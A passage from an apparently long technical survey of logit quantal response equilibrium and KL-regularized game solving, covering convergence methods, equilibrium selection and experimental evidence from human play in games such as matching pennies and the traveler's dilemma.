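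In a zero-sum game, the bound also limits how far average payoffs can be from the value of the game, v. Row's best response to any strategy earns at least v, so in a logit QRE Row averages at least v − τH(p). By the same reasoning about Column, Row averages at most v + τH(q). If training stops short of the exact equilibrium, but a player's regularized payoff is within δ of its maximum, the player can gain at most τH(p) + δ in the original game by changing strategy. Gemp and colleagues prove a similar bound for games with any number of players.

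With a KL penalty, a player who deviates can gain at most τ times the divergence that the deviation adds. The policy that always takes action a has a divergence of log(1/ρ(a)) from the reference policy ρ, so switching to it gains at most τ log(1/ρ(a)).

This bound depends on how rarely the reference policy ρ takes the best action, not on how random the player is. A player can be almost deterministic and still be far from a best response. If ρ takes the best action one time in a thousand, as in the example of the rare honest argument in a debate, the bound is 6.9τ.

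### Which Nash equilibrium the noise selects

In the lying game, the Nash equilibria form a line along which Bob's probability of probing ranges from one half to one. The saddle form shows which of these equilibria the logit QRE approaches as the temperature falls towards zero.

Let (p, q) be the logit QRE and (p\*, q\*) any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Because (p, q) is a saddle point, V(p\*, q) ≤ V(p, q) ≤ V(p, q\*). Written out, the two ends are

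p\*ᵀMq + τH(p\*) − τH(q) ≤ pᵀMq\* + τH(p) − τH(q\*).

The strategy p\* guarantees Row at least v, so the first term on the left is at least v. The strategy q\* holds Row to at most v, so the first term on the right is at most v. Removing both terms therefore preserves the inequality, leaving H(p\*) + H(q\*) ≤ H(p) + H(q). So at every temperature, the logit QRE has at least as much total entropy as any Nash equilibrium, and its limit as the temperature goes to zero must be the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy.

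For Bob this means probing half the time, the lowest rate that still deters lying and so the lowest that a Nash equilibrium allows. His rate approaches one half slowly as the noise shrinks, and the table gives 53.6% at τ = 0.01.

With a KL penalty, the same proof shows that play approaches the Nash equilibrium closest to the reference policies in KL divergence as τ falls to zero. Suppose Bob's reference policy probes 90% of the time and Alice's is uniform. At τ = 0.1, Bob probes 90.1% of the time and Alice lies 0.03% of the time, about one hundredth of her rate when Bob's reference is also uniform. Bob's probing rate approaches 90% as τ falls to zero.

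Many game-playing systems keep the penalty but regularly reset the reference policy to the current one. DeepNash, which reached master level at the board game Stratego, learned this way. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, conjectures that this procedure also selects the highest-entropy equilibrium when the first reference is uniform, and tests the idea on games with known sets of equilibria. One is Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, the rate is 20.1%. Training with resets reached 18.0%, with 99.7% of the maximum entropy, while CFR+, a standard solver that averages past play, reached 6.8%. In each of the 162 random games that both methods solved, training with resets found the highest-entropy equilibrium.

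A deliberately chosen reference can also steer training toward a particular Nash equilibrium. In Leal (2026), *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, training with resets started from a reference at a chosen Nash equilibrium in each of five small games and ended an average of 0.007 from the requested probability. The exception was the upper end of the range in one game, where training ended at 0.186 instead of the requested 0.32. Training with a fixed reference away from the Nash equilibria did worse, and the two players could still gain a combined 0.08 to 0.25 by deviating. Resets remove this bias, but the usual KL penalty for language models keeps the reference fixed.

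### Training that converges

Even when the equilibrium is unique, players can fail to find it. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns, each switching to the logit response to the other's latest strategy. Their strategies settle at the equilibrium when τ = 0.5 but keep swinging forever when τ = 0.1. In the second case, if Alice starts by lying half the time, Bob responds by probing almost every time. Alice then almost stops lying, Bob drops to probing half the time, and Alice goes back to lying 49.9% of the time.

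The remedy is to move gradually. Leonardos and colleagues study players who keep running estimates of what each action pays and play a logit response to those estimates. In the limit of very small steps, let D be the KL divergence of the equilibrium (p\*, q\*) from current play (p, q), added over the two players. With equal temperatures, it changes at the rate

dD/dt = −τ[KL(p\*‖p) + KL(p‖p\*) + KL(q\*‖q) + KL(q‖q\*)].

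These are the same four divergences as in the uniqueness proof. Two of them add up to D, so D shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt) from any starting point that gives every action some probability. Without the bonus, the right side is zero, and in matching pennies the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Leonardos and colleagues found network games in which play cycles when only some players have a positive temperature.

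Real training takes steps of finite size, which can overshoot. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) solves this by adding a trial step. Both players first take a trial step of size η with the update rule from the previous section, then return to where they were and take the real step, using payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy. If η is at most 1/(τ + 2L), where L is the size of the largest payoff, the divergence D shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ητ in every round.

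With L = 1 and τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step reduces D by 4.8% per round, which halves it every 14 rounds. The number of actions has little effect on how many rounds are needed. Starting from uniform play, D is guaranteed to fall below 0.001 within about 150 rounds if each player has two actions, and within about 210 if each has a million. But each round uses the exact expected payoff of every action, which no one could compute for every possible debate transcript.

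The same method finds a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within accuracy ε if τ is set in proportion to ε and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Earlier guarantees for the final strategies of similar methods required the Nash equilibrium to be unique, which would exclude the lying game. Cen and colleagues also show that, in a variant with shrinking steps, a player whose opponent does not follow the rule still does almost as well on average over many rounds as with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Ma proves a similar 1/ε result for network games with a fixed number of stages, if all players know the game and see one another's current strategies.

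Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler method, magnetic mirror descent, which needs no trial step. Given the expected payoffs r of the available actions, each player chooses the strategy p that maximizes

p·r − τKL(p‖ρ) − (1/η)KL(p‖current).

The first penalty pulls the player towards the reference policy, which they call the magnet, and the second keeps the player close to the current strategy. The solution is

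new(a) ∝ [current(a) · ρ(a)^(ητ) · exp(η·r(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

If the strategy stops changing, it is the logit response with reference policy ρ. If η is at most τ/L², each round multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + ητ). With τ = 0.1, L = 1 and the largest allowed η, 0.1, the divergence at least halves every 70 rounds.

Because of the step-size limit, reducing the temperature τ tenfold multiplies the number of rounds needed to guarantee convergence by about 100, compared with about 10 for the look-ahead method. At τ = 0 convergence is not guaranteed, and a version that takes ordinary gradient steps cycles or diverges at any step size. Leal observed a related failure in Kuhn poker, where play with a fixed step size began to cycle when the pull toward a fixed reference fell below about 0.2.

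Sokota and colleagues tested their method on four payoff tables from the board game Diplomacy, the largest 50 by 50. It converged exponentially, as did the two methods of Cen and colleagues. They also tested it on Kuhn poker, the larger Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of the board game Dark Hex. To reach a Nash equilibrium, they either lowered the temperature over time or gradually moved the magnet toward the current strategy. Both versions matched or beat CFR, an older solver, but CFR+ did best.

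Sokota and colleagues tested neural networks on a larger Dark Hex board and a form of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Computing an exact best response is infeasible in games this large, so they trained an opponent to exploit each finished player. Players trained with magnetic mirror descent were much harder to exploit than those trained with either of the two comparison methods. One of these methods was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, whose players did not reliably become less exploitable with more training.

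A higher temperature thus makes training converge faster, but to a point further from the Nash equilibrium. *The Harder Path* (2026) analyzes learning when players see only the payoff of the action they took, and describes the same trade-off.

### Learning from a fixed set of judgments

In these algorithms the players know their expected payoffs, but developers often have only a fixed set of noisy judgments, such as which of two answers a person preferred. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies zero-sum games with a KL penalty in this setting. Its method estimates the payoffs by least squares and then finds the equilibrium of the estimated game. With n judgments, the amount the players could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees gave only 1/√n, so reducing this gain tenfold now requires ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

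The penalty makes this possible because responses change smoothly with payoffs. If the payoff estimates are off by a small amount e, the equilibrium strategies shift by order e/τ. The loss from a slightly wrong strategy is τ times a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the shift, so the loss is of order e²/τ. Since e typically shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/n. Without a penalty, a small error can make a player switch to a different action, and the loss is of order e.

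The data must include enough examples of each player trying other strategies against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Zhang and colleagues also analyze self-play on the estimated game, which adds an error of order 1/√T after T rounds.

Their result measures gains in the regularized game, and the bound contains a factor of 1/τ + 1/τ³, which grows quickly at low temperatures. To get within ε of a Nash equilibrium of the original game, one would set τ in proportion to ε, and the bound would then require on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Methods with the slower 1/√n rate in unregularized games need only on the order of 1/ε². The fast rate therefore helps when the goal is the regularized equilibrium itself.

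Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the 1/n rate to games with several steps, which would include conversations. But their theorem has a condition that is hard to meet. Rearranged, it is

4H²/τ + 4H² log(1/α) ≤ 1,

where H is the number of steps and α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. If the reference policy ever randomizes, α is at most 1/2, and the second term is at least 2.8 even with a single step. The condition can hold only for a deterministic reference policy, and then the KL penalty for any departure is infinite and the players have nothing to learn. As stated, the theorem does not cover language models, whose reference policies are random. The single-step result has no such condition, and Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*,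 obtain a similar rate for some single-step games that are not zero-sum.

### Sequential games

When players move in turn, the noise can affect the choice of a whole plan or each decision separately. An ordinary QRE has one logit response over plans, while an agent QRE, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) introduced in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, has one at each decision point. Suppose Bob sees whether Alice has lied before he decides whether to probe. The ordinary QRE stays the same. At τ = 0.5, Alice still lies 27.1% of the time, and Bob probes 74.7% of her lies. He chooses his plan before he knows whether she will lie, so the benefit of probing a lie counts only in proportion to the chance that she tells one. In the agent QRE, he decides after seeing the lie, when probing is worth 2 more than not probing. He probes 98.2% of lies, and Alice lies 12.7% of the time.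 At τ = 0.1, she lies 3.5% of the time in the ordinary QRE and 0.0045% of the time in the agent QRE. For two-stage games like this one, *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) shows that one can solve the agent QRE backwards from the last move, without searching for a pair of mutually consistent strategies. But the agent QRE's predictions can change when the same game is written with a different sequence of decisions, even if standard theory treats the two versions as equivalent. The convergence theorem of Sokota and colleagues covers the ordinary QRE. When they applied their update separately at each decision, play converged to the agent QRE in all four of their smaller card, dice and board games, but they have no proof that it always does.

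## Experiments with people in two-player games

In most experiments, people play Up more often when Row's payoff at Up-Left rises, as logit QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. However, logit QRE with a single temperature seldom predicts the size of the change correctly for both players, and other models of imperfect play predict many of the same choices.

### Matching pennies over 52 rounds

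McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit QRE to choices from experiments by Jack Ochs, Barry O'Neill, Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. In Ochs's game with X = 4, players met for 52 rounds. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to US cents at 1982 prices, so λ is measured in inverse cents. Row's larger prize was worth 1.11 cents and the smaller one 0.28 cents, while each of Column's prizes was worth 1.11 cents. As before, the Nash prediction is 50% Up and 80% Right.

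| Rounds | Observed: Up, Right | Fitted logit QRE: Up, Right | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 63.4% | 61.6%, 61.7% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 60.7% | 61.0%, 59.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 69.8% | 61.4%, 69.9% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 71.5% | 50.0%, 80.0% | effectively infinite |

The fits in the table are Turocy's recalculations, which reproduce the published values of λ but not the published likelihood. For the first block, Turocy obtains a log-likelihood of −2,796, while McKelvey and Palfrey reported −1,747. The two would agree if the block held about 1,280 choices per role instead of the 2,048 Turocy assumed. The best-fitting λ is the same either way because it depends only on the proportion of times each action was chosen.

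In rounds 33–48, the model matches both frequencies to within half a percentage point using one adjustable parameter. It fits worse at the start, when Row played Up only slightly more than half the time. Row's own-payoff effect grew over the 48 rounds instead of fading with practice, as a beginner's mistake would.

The infinite λ in the last block is weak evidence that play had reached Nash equilibrium, because it comes from only four rounds, in which both players favored the worse action. Against Column's actual play, Up was worth 0.32 cents and Down 0.20, yet Row played Down more often. Against Row's actual play, Left was worth 0.61 cents and Right 0.51, yet Column played Right 71.5% of the time. A logit response never favors the worse action, at any temperature. The fitted λ is infinite because no other logit QRE of the game is closer to the data than the Nash mix. Turocy also fitted each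 player's logit response to the observed frequencies, taking those frequencies as given. For these four rounds, that method gives a λ of zero, which means choosing both actions with equal probability.

### Two zero-sum games

O'Neill's 1987 experiment used a zero-sum game with four actions for each player. Row wins if both choose the first action, or if they choose different actions from the other three. Otherwise Column wins. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose the first action 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

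A logit player favors an action only if it pays more. The first action pays more for Row only when Column chooses it more than 40% of the time, and it pays more for Column only when Row chooses it less than 40% of the time. In a logit QRE, Column must therefore choose the first action more often than Row does. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated a λ of about 1.3, at which Row chooses the first action 36% of the time and Column 43%. Both figures are close to the Nash prediction of 40%, so it takes a lot of data to distinguish logit QRE from Nash equilibrium in this game.

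Rapoport and Boebel (1992) used a larger zero-sum game with five actions. In its Nash equilibrium, both players choose the first action 37.5% of the time, the second 25%, and the other three 12.5% each. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ at about 0.25 for this game. In the logit QRE at that λ, Row chooses the first action about 20% of the time and Column about 36%, so Row is much further from Nash than Column is. The estimated λ was finite in both games, which means the model fitted the choices better with some noise than with none.

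### Matching pennies played once

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had subjects play each game only once, so they could not learn from repeated play what their opponents do. The subjects were economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who had first practiced on other games and earned about $35 on average for a two-hour session. Fifty of them, 25 in each role, played three versions of matching pennies once each. In the symmetric version, the winner receives 80 cents and the other player 40. The other versions change only what Row receives at Up-Left.

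| Row's payoff at Up-Left | Nash: Up, Right | Observed: Up, Right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50%, 50% | 48%, 52% |
| 320 cents | 50%, 87.5% | 96%, 84% |
| 44 cents | 50%, 9% | 8%, 20% |

Row's behavior changed sharply with Row's own payoff, while Column's stayed within about 11 percentage points of the Nash prediction. Goeree and Holt conclude that the Nash prediction works in the symmetric game "only by coincidence." Risk aversion can't explain Row's departure from the Nash prediction, because Column can receive only two amounts, 80 and 40, and so even a risk-averse Column is indifferent only when Row chooses each action half the time. A dislike of unequal outcomes would move the prediction for Row in the wrong direction. If Column resented the outcome where Row gets 320 and Column 40, Row would have to play Down more often to keep Column willing to choose Left.

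A logit QRE predicts the direction of both changes. Goeree and Holt did not fit one to these games, but if both players have the same temperature and care only about their own money, a logit QRE has Row playing Up at most 85% of the time in the 320-cent game and at least 35% of the time in the 44-cent game. With only 25 Rows, the 24 choices of Up in the 320-cent game could have come by chance from a true rate of 85%, but the two in the 44-cent game would come from a true rate of 35% only about twice in a thousand experiments.

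In the 44-cent game, the more expensive mistake was also the more common one, the opposite of what a shared temperature predicts. A Row who played Up lost about 5 cents on average against Column's actual play, and 8% of Rows did so. A Column who played Right lost about 34 cents, and 20% of Columns did so. To fit both rates as logit responses to the opponent's actual play, the temperature must be about 2 cents for Row and 24 cents for Column.

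Logit QRE has also fitted poorly in repeated games. According to Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok's *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007), McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that a logit QRE with one λ did not fit their asymmetric matching pennies games, and proposed a separate λ for each player. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey also rejected a version with independent, identically distributed shocks in their own games, then fitted the data by adding risk aversion. One of those games gives each player a safe action that pays 160 or 200 and a risky one that pays 10 or 370. With risk-neutral players, every logit QRE on the path from uniformly random play to Nash is within a few percentage points of 50–50, so the model cannot produce a strong preference for the safe action.

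Haile and colleagues quote Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong, who wrote in 2004 that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash." The matching pennies results mostly support this claim, though QRE predicts the size of the deviations less well. Whether a good fit is evidence for the theory depends on what the theory rules out.

### The traveler's dilemma

Noise moves play some distance from the mixed Nash equilibrium in matching pennies, but in the traveler's dilemma it can move play from the Nash equilibrium to the opposite end of the range of allowed claims. The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in 1994 with a story about an airline that loses two travelers' identical antiques and asks each to claim compensation. In Goeree and Holt's version, each player claims a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player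 with the higher claim also pays a penalty R to the other.

The best reply to a known claim above 180 is to undercut it by one cent, so a claim of 300 is never a best reply. Once both players rule out 300, they can rule out 299 for the same reason, and so on until only 180 remains. Both players claiming 180 is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, whether the penalty is large or small.

The same fifty people made one claim at each of two values of the penalty R, with other games in between. When R was 180 cents, close to 80% claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5 cents, roughly the same share claimed the maximum, and the average claim was 280.

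The logit response shows how errors produce this. Suppose R is 5 cents and the other player is certain to claim 180. Matching that claim earns 180, and any higher claim earns 175. At a temperature of 10 cents, this 5-cent loss makes each higher claim 61% as likely as 180. But there are 120 higher claims, so the logit response puts a probability of only 1.4% on 180.

If an opponent's claims are spread evenly over the range, raising your own claim by one cent earns you a cent whenever the opponent's claim is higher than your new one. It loses you 5 cents if the opponent's claim equals your old one, and 4 if it equals your new one. The increase is worthwhile as long as more than ten possible claims lie above your old one, so the best claim is about 290. Players who expect errors therefore claim more, which gives others a reason to claim more too. The average claim in the logit QRE at this temperature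 is about 281. With R at 180, even the first step up from 180 loses money against the same opponent, and practically everyone claims 180 in the logit QRE at the same temperature. Goeree and colleagues use this game as their example of how feedback can take a logit equilibrium arbitrarily far from Nash.

The averages agree, but the individual choices differ from the logit predictions. If four-fifths of opponents claim 300, then claiming 299 earns about 3 cents more on average than claiming 300, so a logit player would choose 299 more often than 300. People instead clustered at the maximum of 300. At the high penalty, about a fifth of them claimed more than 180. A logit player with a temperature of 10 cents would do so far less often, because the mistake can forfeit 180 cents.

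Monica Capra, Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Holt ran a repeated version in 1999, with claims from 80 to 200 and a different penalty for each group. The Nash prediction is 80 at every penalty.

| Penalty R | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim, last three rounds | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

With a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, so people moved further from Nash equilibrium as they gained experience. Goeree and Holt report that both the averages and the distributions of claims were close to a logit equilibrium in the final five rounds. This is better evidence for the model than the results of the one-shot game, because the model assumes that players know how often others err, which people can learn in a repeated game.

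Errors can also determine which Nash equilibrium people approach. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170. Each receives the lower of the two efforts, minus c times their own. Any common effort is a Nash equilibrium if c is between 0 and 1. When c was 0.1, most people chose efforts near 170, and when c was 0.9, most chose efforts near 110. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose any effort, the best effort is 164 when c is 0.1 and 116 when c is 0.9. These Nash equilibria are the same for both values of c, because the definition of Nash equilibrium ignores how much a player loses when the other makes an error.

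### Players who misjudge each other

The main models competing with the logit QRE keep the noise, or something like it, but drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. In a level-k model, a level-1 player responds as if the opponent picks at random, a level-2 player responds as if the opponent is level-1, and so on. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed a version of this model in the 1990s.

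The level-k model fits the one-shot matching pennies games well. In the 320-cent game, a level-1 Row expects Left and Right equally often, so Up is worth 180 cents and Down 60, and almost every such Row plays Up. A level-2 Column anticipates this and plays Right. In a logit QRE, Row would also anticipate Column's reply, which makes Up less attractive, so Row plays it less often. It is easier to explain why 96% of Rows chose Up if most of them did not anticipate that reply. But level 1 alone doesn't explain why 84% of Columns chose Right, because a level-1 Column is indifferent between Left and Right.

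A game that the economist David Kreps proposed as a challenge to Nash equilibrium separates the models in another way. Goeree and Holt ran it with these payoffs, in cents. (The label "Safe" is added here.)

| | Left | Middle | Safe | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| **Down** | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

About two-thirds of the people playing Column chose Safe, the only one of Column's actions that is not part of any Nash equilibrium. Row played Up 68% of the time. Against that mix, Safe earned Column 30 cents on average, while Middle lost 1 cent, Left lost 46 and Right lost 157. Because Safe was the best action, a logit QRE can explain its popularity. Adding 300 cents to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, barely changed the pattern, which is evidence against fear of losses as the explanation.

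The other choices fit less well. About a quarter of Columns chose Left and only 8% chose Middle, although Middle was better by 45 cents. A mixture of levels can account for this, with level-1 Columns choosing Safe and level-2 Columns, who are confident that Row will play Up, choosing Left. Each version of the game had only 25 Columns, so the difference comes from a handful of people, but Left was also more common than Middle in the version with higher payoffs.

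Goeree and Holt favor a compromise in which a player reasons through "what I think you think I'll do," with more noise at each step. In 37 simple matrix games, they estimated that the noise grows by a factor of 4.1 per step. If the noise stayed constant and the reasoning converged, the result would be a logit QRE. When the noise grows, other players' choices can surprise a player, as they surely do in one-shot games.

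### Five theories over 200 rounds

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, gave people much more time to learn. In Bonn, 864 students, in 108 separate groups of eight, each played one of 12 two-action games for 200 rounds against changing opponents and saw the result of every round. Like matching pennies, all the games have only a mixed Nash equilibrium. Six are constant-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

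Besides Nash equilibrium and the logit QRE, Selten and Chmura tested three other theories. In one, action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls seven of the opponent's past choices and plays the best response to that sample. In another, payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls six past payoffs from each of their two actions and plays the action with the higher total. The noise in both theories comes from the small samples, and there is no temperature to estimate.

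Impulse balance equilibrium, devised by Selten, is based on regret. After each round, a player feels a pull towards the other action if it would have paid more, and in equilibrium the pulls in the two directions cancel out. Any amount by which a player falls short of the payoff they could have guaranteed is a loss, and losses count twice. In one game Row gets 10 at Up-Left, 0 at Up-Right, 9 at Down-Left and 10 at Down-Right, and Column gets a fixed total minus Row's payoff. At Up-Right, Row gets 10 less than Down would have paid. Down would have guaranteed 9, so 9 of that shortfall counts again, and the pull towards Down is 19. At Down-Left, the pull towards Up is only 1. Some of the five theories are hard to tell apart, as their predictions for this game show.

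| Theory | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| Logit QRE, temperature of 1 point | 4% | 63% |
| Action sampling | 6% | 66% |
| Payoff sampling | 7% | 64% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |

Selten and Chmura used one λ for all 12 games and measured the squared distance between each theory's predictions and the observed frequencies. They ranked impulse balance first, then payoff sampling, action sampling, the logit QRE and Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also called *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected several errors in these calculations and found that Nash clearly fits worst and that the other four perform about equally well.

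Selten and Chmura accepted the corrections. In a reply under the same title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) argued that "about equally well" overstates the logit QRE's performance. They used a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. No comparison favored the logit QRE over payoff sampling, impulse balance or action sampling. Payoff sampling beat it over all games at the 5% level and in the constant-sum games at the 0.1% level. Impulse balance beat it at the 0.1% level, but only in the non-constant-sum games. Action sampling beat it over all games only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. All four concepts beat Nash equilibrium at the 1% level or better, both overall and in each type of game.

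The two sides also disagreed about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues reanalyzed other experiments and found that the other non-Nash theories fit better than impulse balance once they also give losses extra weight. Selten and colleagues answered that this result comes from a single game. In the Bonn data, the extra weight made both sampling theories fit worse. It improved the fit of the logit QRE in the games that are not constant-sum and worsened it in the constant-sum games, with no significant difference overall. Loss aversion therefore cannot fully explain why impulse balance does well.

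Selten and colleagues also prefer impulse balance because it has no parameters to estimate. A logit QRE needs a value of λ before it can make predictions, and the best-fitting λ varied widely across the data sets in this dispute. The logit QRE fits slightly worse than the sampling theories and much better than Nash equilibrium.

### Thousands of games, played once

Most of these experiments used a few hand-picked games, and a theory can look good or bad depending on which games are chosen. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) used a computer to generate 1,208 two-action games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately. The participants were 4,673 Americans recruited through the website Prolific. Each played 20 of the games once and learned the results only at the end, for 93,460 choices in total.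 Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 cents, and each person received a bonus based on one of their games. Zhu and colleagues excluded games without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, such as matching pennies, so the study cannot test the own-payoff effect in mixed equilibria.

A neural network was trained to predict, from the payoffs alone, how often people chose each action. A model's "completeness" is its accuracy on games held back from the fitting, on a scale where random guessing is 0% and the network is 100%.

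| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Logit QRE | 76.5% |
| Logit QRE with risk aversion | 78% |
| Level 1 with logit noise | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with logit noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Logit QRE with risk aversion and mistaken beliefs about noise | 86% |
| Level 2 with the same additions | 86% |
| Level 3 with the same additions | 86.5% |

The score for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy because it uses only the correlation-based half of the measure. By squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than random guessing (0.163 against 0.088), since it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action when many people do not. The logit QRE reduced the error to 0.027. Most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium therefore comes from letting people sometimes choose worse actions.

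The assumption that players anticipate each other correctly adds much less. A noisy level-1 model, in which players ignore their opponent's incentives, does as well as the logit QRE, and better once both include risk aversion. The logit QRE improves most when players can misjudge how noisy their opponents are, which gives up part of the definition of a QRE. After that change, the equilibrium and level-k models are practically tied. They stayed close when Zhu and colleagues tested the fitted models on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people, with squared errors of 0.0166 for the equilibrium model, 0.0160 for level 2 and 0.0167 for level 3.

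All these models use the same noise in every game. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the noise and the beliefs about opponents' noise separately for each game, completeness rose to 95% for the equilibrium version and 96% for level 2. Letting players' own noise vary helped much more than letting their beliefs vary. People were noisier in games that take more steps of reasoning to solve or require harder trade-offs between payoffs, and less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. In the follow-up, people took longer and were less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on a complexity index built from such features, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). Their choices also responded less to differences in expected payoff in these games, as if the temperature were higher.

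## What the fitted temperature measures and whether data can refute the model

Logit QRE fits many experiments fairly well with one adjustable number, the temperature. A good fit is stronger evidence for a model the more behavior the model rules out. Haile and colleagues proved that if the noise may take any form, some QRE matches any set of choice probabilities in a single game, as long as every action has a positive probability. The logit formula rules out a great deal of behavior, but the fitted temperature changes with people's role, the stakes and the game.

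### Noise that can fit anything

Goeree and colleagues consider one person choosing between options worth 1 and 2, and show how to choose the noise so that the worse option wins as often as one likes. For example, it wins 90% of the time if the better option's payoff has no shock and the worse option's payoff has a shock of +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. This shock averages zero, but 90% of the time it raises the worse option's total to 3, which beats 2.

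These two shocks have different distributions, but the construction also works with identical ones. Suppose the better option's shock is uniform between −10 and 10, and the worse option's shock is always 2 higher, except that 20 is subtracted whenever this would put it above 10. Each shock on its own is uniform between −10 and 10, but 90% of the time the worse option's shock is higher by 2, which more than offsets its disadvantage of 1.

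The same is true when there is an opponent. Given the opponent's observed play, each action has a fixed expected payoff, so each player faces a one-person problem like this one. For more than two actions, Haile and colleagues put the actions in any order and give earlier ones larger shocks, both good and bad. The player then chooses the first action with a good shock, or the last action if all the earlier ones have bad shocks. To produce probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first action needs a good shock half the time and the second 60% of the time.

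An unknown reference policy ρ gives the same freedom. For any positive probabilities p(a), setting ρ(a) proportional to p(a)·exp(−u(a)/τ) makes p the best response under a KL penalty. In the example with τ = 1, a player whose reference policy takes the worse option 96% of the time will take it 90% of the time. Behavior in one game therefore cannot refute the regularized model unless something else fixes ρ.

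### Four axioms, and what logit noise adds

Goeree and colleagues accept the theorem and reply that nobody should allow such noise in the first place. They define a regular QRE as an equilibrium in which every player's responses satisfy four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: an action becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
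- Monotonicity: a better action is more likely than a worse one.

Most of the model's testable content comes from monotonicity, the requirement that actions with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often. Plausible noise can violate it. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their payoffs are subject to independent normal shocks with variance 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option is then chosen about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Monotonicity is guaranteed if the shocks are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

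In Ochs's matching pennies game with X = 4, monotonicity requires Row to favor Up whenever Column plays Right less than 80% of the time, and Column to favor Right whenever Row plays Up more than half the time. Both can hold only if Up is between 50% and 100% and Right is between 50% and 80%, a region that covers 15% of all possible outcomes. The first three blocks of Ochs's rounds fall inside this region, and the last four rounds fall outside it. Goeree and colleagues also prove that Row plays Up more often as X rises in any regular QRE, provided the response rule stays the same. This own-payoff effect therefore supports a very broad class of models, including logit.

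Logit noise with a shared temperature shrinks the region to a curve. If Column plays Right 61% of the time in this game, Row must play Up 72% of the time. When both players have three actions, four probabilities must all lie on a single curve, which can be a severe test but isn't always. Haile and colleagues point to a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper in which each player has one action that risks a loss of 15. Players seldom take that action in a logit QRE unless λ is very low. The other two actions have probabilities of about 40% and 54% at λ = 0.3, and 16% and 82% at λ = 1, so adjusting λ lets the model match almost any split that favors the better one. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the outcomes the model allows in a particular game before interpreting a good fit.

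Giving each player a separate temperature removes much of the restriction. Goeree and colleagues show that in asymmetric matching pennies, a logit QRE with two temperatures can reach every point that the four axioms allow.

### Tests across games

Comparing games gives the model more chances to fail, but only with some assumption about how the noise carries over from one game to another. The strongest assumption that Haile and colleagues consider is invariance: a player's shocks have the same distribution whatever the payoffs are. By the result of Hofbauer and Sandholm, such a player behaves as if maximizing expected payoff minus a fixed penalty V. Suppose the player chooses p when the expected payoffs are u, and p′ when they are u′. Then

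p·u − V(p) ≥ p′·u − V(p′) and p′·u′ − V(p′) ≥ p·u′ − V(p).

Adding the two inequalities cancels V and leaves

(p′ − p)·(u′ − u) ≥ 0.

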